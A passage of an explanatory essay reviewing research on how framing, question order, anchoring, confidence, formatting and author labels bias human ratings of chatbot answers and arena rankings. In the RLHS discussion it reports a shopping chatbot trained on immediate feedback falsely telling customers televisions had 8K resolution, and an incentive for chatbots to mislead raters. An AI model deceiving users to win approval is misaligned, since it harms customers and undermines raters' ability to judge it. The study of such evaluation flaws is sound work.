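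Part of the stronger correlation would probably appear without any priming, because the people with the checklist supplied both the marks and the scores, while the other group's scores were compared with marks made by other people. Suppose one annotator notices a wrong date in a summary, marks an error and gives a 3. Another misses it, marks nothing and gives a 5. Each person's score is consistent with their own marks, even if both would have given the same scores without the checklist. In a better test, a third group would mark the errors, and the researchers would compare both groups' scores with those marks.

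The average scores changed only slightly:

| Who wrote the output | Score without the checklist | Score after the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| People | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Annotators who had not used the checklist ranked Falcon first, while those who had used it ranked MPT first, which had made fewer errors of most kinds than Falcon. The texts written by people fell from third place without the checklist to last with it. Hosking and colleagues report that these texts got the lowest scores, but this is true only for annotators who had used the checklist.

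These gaps are too small to show that a checklist changes rankings. Falcon's lead without the checklist was 0.03 points. In the second experiment, which used new outputs and replaced the human texts with another model's, the two groups ranked the five models in the same order, apart from one tie.

Both groups answered nearly the same final question, so a difference between their scores would count as a framing effect. That effect would not necessarily be bad, because annotators who had just looked up the facts knew more about the outputs, and a developer might reasonably trust their scores more.

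### Spotting a feature or judging a violation

Safety evaluations often rely on yes-or-no questions. A developer can give annotators a rule and ask whether an output breaks it, or ask whether the output has any of the features the rule prohibits and then apply the rule without the annotators. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods produce different verdicts, though logically they should agree. The study used photographs and forum comments rather than model outputs.

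The photographs showed clothing, meals and dogs. For each of the four sets, the researchers invented a rule that prohibited three features. The rule for school meals, for example, prohibited high sugar content. One group never saw the rule and said whether each feature was present. If someone said yes to any of the three, the researchers counted a violation. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each set had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each way.

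Asking about features produced more violations in all four sets. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Of these, forum comments are the most similar to model outputs, and they had one of the smaller gaps. When the researchers tested each item separately, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Chance could explain the figure for comments, because the test allows a false positive rate of up to 5%. But the average gap across all the comments was far too consistent to be due to chance.

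Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was broken, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. If so, the gap might be smaller for chatbot answers, since calling an answer unsafe doesn't accuse a person of anything. But the gaps were largest for meals and dogs, not for people's clothes or comments, which fits this explanation poorly.

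The gap may also be partly arithmetic, because someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. Suppose people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, independently. They would flag 1 - 0.95³ = 14% of harmless items. If people who judge the rule directly also make a mistake 5% of the time, they would flag only 5%, so there would be a 9-point gap even if nobody were being lenient.

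Missing context does not fully explain the difference in verdicts. A skirt that looks short in an office might not look short at a party, so people who don't know the rule could have a different standard in mind. The researchers therefore told a third group how the features would be used, such as to decide whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's verdicts still differed significantly from those of people who judged whether the rule was broken.

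Machine learning models trained on the feature answers also wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on people's verdicts about the rule. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from discarding at least half of the training data.

### What this could do to a harm rate

Applying these results to chatbots requires an inference. The gaps in percentage points can't carry over directly, because a harm rate of 3% can't fall by 8 points. The proportional change could still be large if many of the flagged answers are borderline. In most of Balagopalan and colleagues' sets, the two questions were more likely to produce different verdicts on items people disagreed about.

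Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 10 are clearly harmful, 40 are borderline and 950 are harmless. Annotators always recognize the clear cases. They flag 60% of the borderline answers when asked about features and 40% when asked about the rule.

| Question | Clearly harmful answers flagged | Borderline answers flagged | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a prohibited feature? | 10 | 24 | 3.4% |
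| Does it break the rule? | 10 | 16 | 2.6% |

The harm rate would fall by almost a quarter without any change in the model. If the developer had changed the question between tests of two versions of a chatbot, the drop would look like an improvement in the model.

The drop would be larger on a test with more borderline cases, and some safety datasets contain many. In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most about prompts in the middle to upper range of harm.

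### Which harms count

Safety benchmarks also ask annotators different questions. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test, annotators read a specific safety rule and decided whether an answer violated it. For *GrandGuard* (2026), which covers older people's conversations with chatbots, annotators used their own judgment and marked an answer unsafe if it could plausibly contribute to harm.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a hot bath for stiff joints and doesn't mention that standing up afterwards can cause dizziness. That answer could plausibly contribute to a fall, but it might not break any written rule. A careful annotator could call it unsafe if asked about possible harm and acceptable if asked about rule violations, so comparing harm rates from the two questions would be misleading.

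The definition of a harm can matter even more than the form of the question. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4, rather than human annotators, classify 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark built around harmful requests, under six definitions of each harm. Four definitions came from published safety guidelines. The researchers wrote the other two, a paragraph and a detailed document they call a constitution, which is more than 300 lines long for harassment.

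The choice of definition hardly mattered for hate speech, where any two definitions led to different labels for only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000, but for non-violent crime the labels differed for 209 to 587 per 1,000. "Non-violent crime" could cover anything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, and a short definition doesn't specify which to include. Two developers could therefore each publish a rate for it and be counting largely different things.

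A more detailed definition doesn't necessarily make people agree. Berlin and Swanda also had people label the conversations using the full constitution. On non-violent crime, three people failed to reach a unanimous verdict on 301 conversations per 1,000, compared with 84 for three language models that read the same document. The people sometimes put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, instead of judging whether it also counted as non-violent crime. They also flagged alarming language without working through the rules. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such long documents in mind. But they didn't have people use the shorter definitions, so we can't tell from their results whether those would have worked better.

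Annotators may misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, but some annotators marked it unsafe when only the user had said something harmful. Such judgments would inflate the measured harm rate of a chatbot that handles hostile users well.

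Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the task. They fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels to see which features of a conversation predict an "unsafe" verdict, then compared it with a model fitted to experts' labels. They inferred the misunderstanding from this comparison, without asking the annotators about their reasoning. Someone who believes a chatbot should never stay friendly with a hateful user might produce the same pattern after reading the question correctly. In other cases, annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Oesterling and colleagues attribute those verdicts to the instructions, which didn't make clear whether changing the subject was good enough.

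Berlin and Swanda ask for two labels to avoid such confusion. One records whether anyone tried to cause or obtain harm, and the other records whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, only the label for intent applies.

### Wordings that should be interchangeable

There is less evidence about different wordings of the same question. To check their main result, Balagopalan and colleagues asked some people whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule, and found no significant difference. Nor did it matter whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features. Both checks used only part of the data, so they may have missed small effects.

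Wording might have more influence when people choose between two options. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites research on choices between an exciting vacation, with many advantages and drawbacks, and a safer one with few of either. People tend to pick the exciting vacation both when asked which one they prefer and when asked which one to cancel, presumably because the first question draws attention to advantages and the second to drawbacks.

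The same could happen with two replies to the prompt about the dead dog if one contained a moving story and a tactless joke and the other was short and bland. Annotators might pick the reply with the joke whether they were asked which reply was better or which was worse. RLHF projects usually ask only which answer is better. *Reward Model Interpretability* suggests that this could make reward models less sensitive to harmful content, but its experiments tested reward models, not annotators.

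The 15-person survey by Ghafouri and colleagues is limited evidence that wording changes people's judgments. Participants rated two pairs of prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 100, and the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them (p = 0.025). But if wording had no effect, at least one of two such tests would still give a result that strong about 5% of the time.

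The results are also hard to reconcile. Only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. Yet the standard deviation of 11.5 between the two shifts implies that the average for one pair moved by more than 25 points. That would require both of these people to swing from one end of the scale to the other and everyone else to move almost 15 points in the same direction.

In these two pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues reworded the request that people were judging, not the question about it. In the pair they print, which concerns reverse-engineering an app, both versions had the same question below them: "Would an accurate and helpful response be harmful in the real world?" The 90 *PluriHarms* annotators who rated both of these requests gave them almost the same average score. The survey also included a change to the question itself, from how much people "like" an answer to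 how much they "prefer" it, but Ghafouri and colleagues give no separate result for that change.

The wording of a question can also change an LLM judge's verdict. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted a language model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. People may react to different changes, so a developer would have to test a new wording on people. To compare asking which answer is "better" with asking which is "worse", the developer could show annotators the same pairs of answers and randomly assign each annotator one of the two questions. If the wording has no effect and 60% of annotators asked for the better answer choose A, about 60% of those asked for the worse answer should choose B.

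## Do presentation order, earlier items and timing change the verdict?

To compare "better" with "worse" fairly, the developer would also have to control where each answer appears on the page, because position might influence the choice. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by which output, item or question comes first. Order effects are hard to avoid because one answer has to be on the left, one question has to come first, and most annotators judge many items in a row. Timing can matter too, because annotators usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

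### The answer on the left

Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of this gap came from slight preferences, with the second answer called "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression, but they also say that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness ratings fit both explanations. Second answers got the higher rating more often (39.3% against 33.9%), which would happen if they were better or if reading them last made them seem better.

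Assigning the sides at random removes the second explanation. De Langis, Walker and colleagues did this in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), where 300 annotators judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The study found no preference for either side (p = 0.593). With about 2,900 usable judgments, that p-value implies a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%. A sample this size would almost certainly have revealed a side preference as large as the gap in Wang's data.

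In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. The first-listed model won 49.94% of them, but this may not be further evidence against a side preference. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the figure is consistent with the balanced construction of the data release. If the compilers balanced which model came first, the figure would be close to 50% whichever side visitors favored.

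In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 75 crowd workers each compared 15 pairs of chatbot answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted how often people picked the answer shown first both times and how often they picked the answer shown second both times, and reported the larger figure, 20%.

That could be inconsistency rather than a side preference. Someone with no side preference who picks the answer they prefer 72% of the time would pick the first answer in both orders for 0.72 × 0.28 = 20% of pairs, and the second answer in both orders just as often. A gap between the two figures would be evidence of a side preference, but Koo and colleagues report only one of them for people. Language models can be far more sensitive to position. One of Koo's LLM judges picked the last answer in both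 orders for 95% of pairs, and in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided between 8% and 84% of a model's choices.

People may favor different positions depending on how many answers they see. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, showed crowd workers questions from an English-language forum, with human-written answers in random order. With two answers, workers picked the last one more often than the first, which fits the idea that the most recent answer makes a stronger impression. With eight, they favored answers near the top, perhaps because reading all eight was too much work. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, so the eight-answer result may be more relevant to similar projects.

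Swapping positions works for two answers, but with longer lists developers would have to shuffle the whole list.

### How annotators read before choosing

De Langis and colleagues also recorded what annotators read by blurring the text and having them move the mouse over it to reveal the words. Some annotators complained that this slowed them down, so people may read differently on an ordinary page.

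Annotators reread something in 54% of tasks. They reread the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of tasks, and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check by annotators who had already decided. But the mouse data can't show when annotators made up their minds, so reading an answer last may instead have made them more likely to choose it.

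Annotators often chose an answer before they finished reading. They skipped more words in the answers they rejected, and they skipped the most words near the end. Some annotators may therefore miss a false claim or a dangerous instruction in a chatbot's last paragraph.

Checking whether annotators agree wouldn't necessarily reveal that they had skimmed, because people who skip the same ending will miss the same error and can still agree. Annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the judgments, but their study had no gold labels that would reveal shared errors. They suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer.

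Reading patterns might help developers find doubtful judgments. Annotators who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often. However, they may have done so because those answers were closer in quality.

### Which question comes first

Annotators often answer several questions about the same output. The most direct evidence on how question order affects safety judgments comes from tweets, not model outputs. In *Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labeled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, according to a summary in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023).

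Perhaps people who had already called a tweet offensive felt less need to add the harsher label. The order affected the milder label much less. People called 33.8% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

In a larger follow-up experiment, Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts. Three people judged each of 3,000 tweets in each layout.

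| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

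Asking about hate speech first raised the rate of hate speech labels by only 1.4 percentage points when people answered both questions about each tweet before moving on, and by 1.7 points when they went through all the tweets once for each question. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as statistically significant (p < 0.01). But that difference is only about two standard errors even if all the judgments were independent, and judgments by the same person are usually correlated.

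The layout made a bigger difference than the order. The highest hate speech rate for the same tweets was a quarter higher than the lowest. Annotators chose each label least often when both were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common, because it needs the fewest clicks. Someone who has selected one label can move on without thinking about the other, whereas separate screens require an answer to each question.

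Fatigue may also have affected the labels. When people went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came in the second round. The share of tweets labeled offensive, for example, fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. A developer who always asks about safety last might therefore find fewer problems than one who asks about it first.

Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small and now dated language model, separately on the labels from each layout. They tested each version on 750 other tweets, using people's labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Training on labels from the single screen gave the worst results for offensive language.

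Models trained on labels from one layout did not do better on test labels from that layout, as they might have if each layout had produced labels with a distinct standard. But the models did disagree on individual tweets. Agreement between models from different layouts ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech, where 1 is perfect. Models trained on two sets of labels from the same layout would also have disagreed somewhat, and the experiment did not measure how much. It also had no gold labels, so it can't show which layout gave the most valid judgments.

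### What annotators have judged before

An annotator who rates answers one at a time has little to compare the first one with. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this problem with circles, which can be ranked correctly by size. They showed 240 people five circles one at a time, covering every possible order. Participants estimated where each circle ranked in the whole set, from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%, and could not change a score later.

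The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest got somewhat higher scores. People seem to have avoided the ends of the scale until they had a better idea of the range of sizes.

Wang and Pananjady describe this behavior with a formula. If the circle in position t is the r-th smallest so far, then

predicted score = r/(t + 1)

The first circle always gets 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. The researchers prove that this rule minimizes the expected squared error for someone who thinks every order is equally likely and can't revise earlier scores. But it can still put circles in the wrong order. Suppose the smallest comes first and the second smallest comes last:

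| Position | Size (1 = smallest) | Rank so far | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Wang and Pananjady showed 50 people a sequence of circles in which the last was larger than the first, and 40 of them gave the larger one the lower score. Sixteen of those 40 correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger. When another 50 people saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, only one gave the larger one the lower score.

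In a third experiment, 25 people saw five small circles followed by five large ones, and another 25 saw the five large circles twice. The last five circles were the same for both groups, but their average score was 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones. The scores should have differed, because people had to rate each circle relative to its whole set, which made the correct average 8 for the first group and 5.5 for the second.

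If annotators drift towards judging each answer relative to the ones before it, a mediocre answer will score higher after a run of bad ones. This would be an error on a scale that is supposed to mean the same thing throughout, as most scales for chatbot answers are. Circles are much simpler than text, and the effect may be smaller for experienced annotators, who already have some idea of what to expect.

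Shuffling the items separately for each annotator would prevent the sequence from consistently favoring one model. It would not remove the effect of earlier items on individual scores, which matters if a developer uses those scores to train a reward model. Developers could also give annotators practice items that cover the full range of quality before they start, or let them revise their earlier scores.

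### Numbers and opinions on the page

Annotators can also use a number on the page as a starting point for their ratings. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers use magnitude estimation to rate the readability and coherence of chatbot replies to Reddit conversations. Some workers also saw a reference reply from the original conversation with a score of 100 for each quality, while others saw neither the reply nor the score. The researchers also varied whether workers rated the two qualities on one screen or on separate screens.

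| | Both qualities on one screen | One quality per screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without → with the reference | 58.9 → 72.9 | 61.3 → 69.0 |
| Consistency for readability | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| Consistency for coherence | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.15 → 0.73 |

With the reference, average ratings moved towards 100, and consistency rose in three of the four cases. Santhanam and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but acknowledge they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the reply. The higher ratings aren't necessarily less valid. Without a reference, workers have to invent their own scale, so one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. An example of a reply worth 100 gives them a common scale, which is the purpose of the method.

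A common starting point can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose two annotators rate the answers to the planet question for truthfulness, and both wrongly think the Venus answer is slightly better. One gives Venus 40 and Mercury 30, and the other gives them 80 and 70. Then both see a reference answer worth 100 and adjust down from it, giving Venus 90 and Mercury 80. They now agree perfectly because the reference removed the difference between their scales, but that difference didn't cause their mistake, and they still prefer the wrong answer.

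Anchors can also change which answer people choose. Koo and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of answers with a made-up claim that 85% of people believed one of the two systems was better. Each pair appeared twice, and the claim favored a different answer each time. People sided with the supposed majority both times for 47% of the pairs. Someone who ignored the claim would do this for at most 25% of pairs on average, the rate expected from random choice. An irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that a system likes apples and oranges, had a smaller effect (35%).

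These workers earned $2.50 for 30 comparisons, and some may have welcomed a shortcut. But the result supports the common practice of hiding other people's votes. Suggestions from an AI could influence annotators in the same way, and if every annotator sees the same wrong suggestion, agreement may rise while accuracy falls.

### Judging advice before and after the outcome

Annotators usually judge advice before anyone has followed it. To test how much this matters, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping chatbots from the same small language model. They trained one on feedback given at the end of each conversation, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other on feedback given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model played the customer and supplied the feedback for both.

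The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked one of the chatbots about the products on offer. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then found out whether it met the requirement and could return it. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
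|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit to the customer | -0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit was -1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

Judged by first ratings alone, the chatbots looked equally good, but customers of the one trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Its first ratings had no significant correlation with how much customers benefited. In one example, a model trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Customers couldn't see the specifications, so a false claim could please them as much as a true one until they learned the outcome.

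The second rating was based on new information, so the drop in satisfaction is not a framing effect. Something similar would happen if annotators rated the Venus answer, learned that the correct answer was Mercury, and rated it again. More annotators would not have corrected the first ratings, because everyone lacked that information.

Liang and colleagues argue that judging in hindsight removes an incentive for the chatbot to mislead. If annotators have to predict how useful the advice will be, a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic. It can't do this if annotators see an outcome that doesn't depend on its claims. Their results support this for shopping, but a language model supplied the training feedback, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human annotators.

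Outcomes that depend heavily on luck can also mislead annotators. Sound investment advice can lose money and reckless advice can make money, so an annotator who judged by the result would sometimes reward the worse advice. Some outcomes are hard to obtain or simulate. A user who followed a chatbot's advice on comforting a friend whose dog had died could report how the friend reacted, but a hired annotator could only guess.

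## Do style, confidence and author labels change the verdict?

The shopping chatbot's false claim about 8K televisions pleased customers who had no way to check it. Annotators can often check an answer, but they may not bother if it sounds confident. In the planet example, someone in a hurry might well trust the wrong answer, which opens with "Venus", over the right one, which opens with "Probably Mercury".

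### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving five language models instructions about style. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another was to be cautious and uncertain, and two more were to use simple or complex language. Some outputs were produced without an instruction. As in the first experiment, separate groups of annotators marked errors and rated overall quality, this time for 1,500 outputs. A third group rated how assertive and complex each text was, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. None of the annotators saw the instructions.

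The table shows how often annotators found factual errors, and how often the researchers found them when they checked a sample themselves. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

| Hidden instruction | Errors according to annotators | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

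By the researchers' count, the assertive answers had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones. A developer who relied on the annotators would conclude that the assertive answers had less than a third as many. The ranking reversed because annotators missed about 43% of the errors in cautious answers and 91% in assertive ones, assuming that the errors they did mark were real.

The researchers checked only 300 outputs across five conditions, so the three percentages correspond to roughly 6, 12 and 14 outputs with errors. That is too few to be confident that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. The evidence that annotators missed more errors in the assertive answers is somewhat stronger, at about two standard errors.

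The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so annotators had less to check. A cleaner test would change only the tone of an answer with a known error. For the planet question, some annotators could see "Venus" and "Probably Mercury", while others could see "Probably Venus" and "Mercury".

Combining annotators' judgments by majority vote, as Hosking and colleagues did in their first experiment, can hide errors too. Suppose each annotator independently notices a particular kind of error 25% of the time. If four annotators vote and a tie counts as half an error, the recorded error rate will be about 16% of the true rate.

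Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between annotators' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that people reward confidence, and the researchers say they can't tell which way the relationship runs. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors annotators reported.

All five models date from 2023, and the percentages might be quite different for current ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested assertive phrasing more recently, but with LLM judges instead of people. Making one of two answers sound more confident shifted the judges' verdicts towards it by about 4 to 11 percentage points under ordinary prompting, and by 2 points or less under the most resistant prompting method. This test doesn't measure whether people have become more or less easily swayed since 2023.

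### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula

Visitors to a public leaderboard also see answers with different layouts. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind what is now Arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The group adjusted the ranking for answer length and markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text), and the ranking changed (LMSYS, *Does style matter?*, 2024). This adjustment was the first version of style control.

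Zilinskas and colleagues applied an extended version of it to the French arena Compar:IA. Their formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with extra terms:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + ...)))

As before, a and b are the two models' scores. d₁ is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. If d₁ = 1, A's answer has more bold text than B's by a typical amount. g₁ is the weight of that feature, which the researchers estimate from the votes together with the models' scores. The other terms cover features such as headings and length in the same way.

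Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning. That makes g₁ = ln(1.11), or about 0.104. Between two models with equal scores, the one with one standard deviation more bold text would win 52.6% of the time.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers typically have two standard deviations more bold text. The log-odds of 60% are about 0.41. Each standard deviation of bold text adds 0.104, so bold text accounts for 2 × 0.104 = 0.21 of A's lead. Style control subtracts this, leaving 0.20, which is equivalent to winning 55% of votes.

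### What French voters chose

The study covers 137,293 votes that picked a winner, and its full analysis uses 127,092 of them, on 116 models. The researchers ignored any chat after the vote, so they measured only what people had seen when they chose.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning, each formatting feature tested alone | Change in odds of winning, all features tested together |
|---|---|---|
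| Bold text | +27.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | +16.8% |

The first column exaggerates the role of each feature. Long answers tend to have headings, lists and bold text together, so a feature tested alone also gets credit for the features that appear with it. The second column still depends on how the formula divides that shared credit, and Zilinskas and colleagues consider only the figures for bold text and vocabulary reasonably stable.

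The vocabulary measure is the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to the answer's length. Voters may enjoy varied writing, but they may also prefer answers with more specific content, which uses more names and technical terms. Leaving out capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names, reduced the figure only to 13.3%, but that doesn't rule out other kinds of specific content.

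Length mattered most when answers were short. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. Swapping the answers' positions does not reduce this length effect.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The overall order changed less than these examples suggest, since the ratings before and after adjustment correlated at 0.93.

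### Is formatting a bias or part of the answer?

Votes alone can't show whether style control makes a ranking fairer. It does if formatting sways voters without helping them. But if headings and bold text make an answer easier to use, or if better models also organize their answers better, style control takes away credit that models earned.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that format more also have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This would happen if good models format well, but also if formatting wins votes. Adding a separate score for each model helps a little, because it removes stable differences between models. With those scores, the increase in odds associated with bold text fell from 29.1% to 11.0%. But one answer from a model may have more bold text than another because it covers more points, and the formula would still count this as style.

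Some results suggest that voters reward formatting where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Bold text was positively associated with winning in eight of the nine reported task types. The exception was translation, where bold text serves little purpose, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a positive effect. Voters who simply liked markup would presumably reward it in every task. However, the researchers sorted the requests by keywords and did not validate this method.

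The results for longer conversations fit bias somewhat better. Bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. The figure for vocabulary fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely on appearance until they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or read more carefully from the start.

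Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the leaderboard for formatting made it agree better with seven measures based on tests that have correct answers, as it should if formatting were mostly bias. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven measures and the full adjustment lowered it on six, though none of these declines was statistically conclusive. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the correlation across 38 models was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

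This counts against presenting the adjusted ranking as a better measure of capability, but it doesn't show that the raw ranking is better. Most of the seven measures test science, mathematics or programming, while visitors to Compar:IA may want help with other tasks, such as writing a letter. The comparison also left out some of the models that moved most. For example, style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026. GPT-5.3 was not among the 38 models compared, so the comparison can't show whether that rise reflects its capability.

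Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment in which an arena randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the words the same. The experiment would show whether formatting itself changes votes, but not whether that change is a bias, because people might vote for bold text that helps them find what they need. Gold labels could help on factual questions. If putting the wrong answer "Venus" in bold led more annotators to choose it, few developers would count that effect as part of the answer's quality.

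### How arenas use style control now

Style control has spread beyond the original blog post. Compar:IA turns it on by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in the method for another public ranking. Arena published both raw and style-controlled rankings in July 2026, the date of the version Zilinskas and colleagues used. In Arena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues experimented with adding emoji and emotional tone to the controls, because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone and a good answer may go together, which is the same problem Zilinskas and colleagues have with formatting.

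Arena doesn't adjust all its rankings for style. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched its ranking of search models to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study how.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to adjust for two other influences, adding a term for each. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and in these votes people favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Adjusting for position is easy to justify, since being on the left doesn't make an answer better. The adjustment for company is more debatable, like the one for formatting, because a model from the same company might continue the conversation more smoothly.

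### Labels that name a human or an AI

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested how author labels affect people's choices between human and AI texts. Crowd workers compared texts by people with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1. The texts reworded encyclopedia paragraphs for readability, summarized news or argued for a position. Some workers saw correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), some saw the labels swapped and some saw none. The study collected 16,200 judgments. The table shows how often workers chose the human-written text, whatever its label.

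| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarizing | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI texts and were little better than chance at telling who had written them. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 32 to 37 percentage points.

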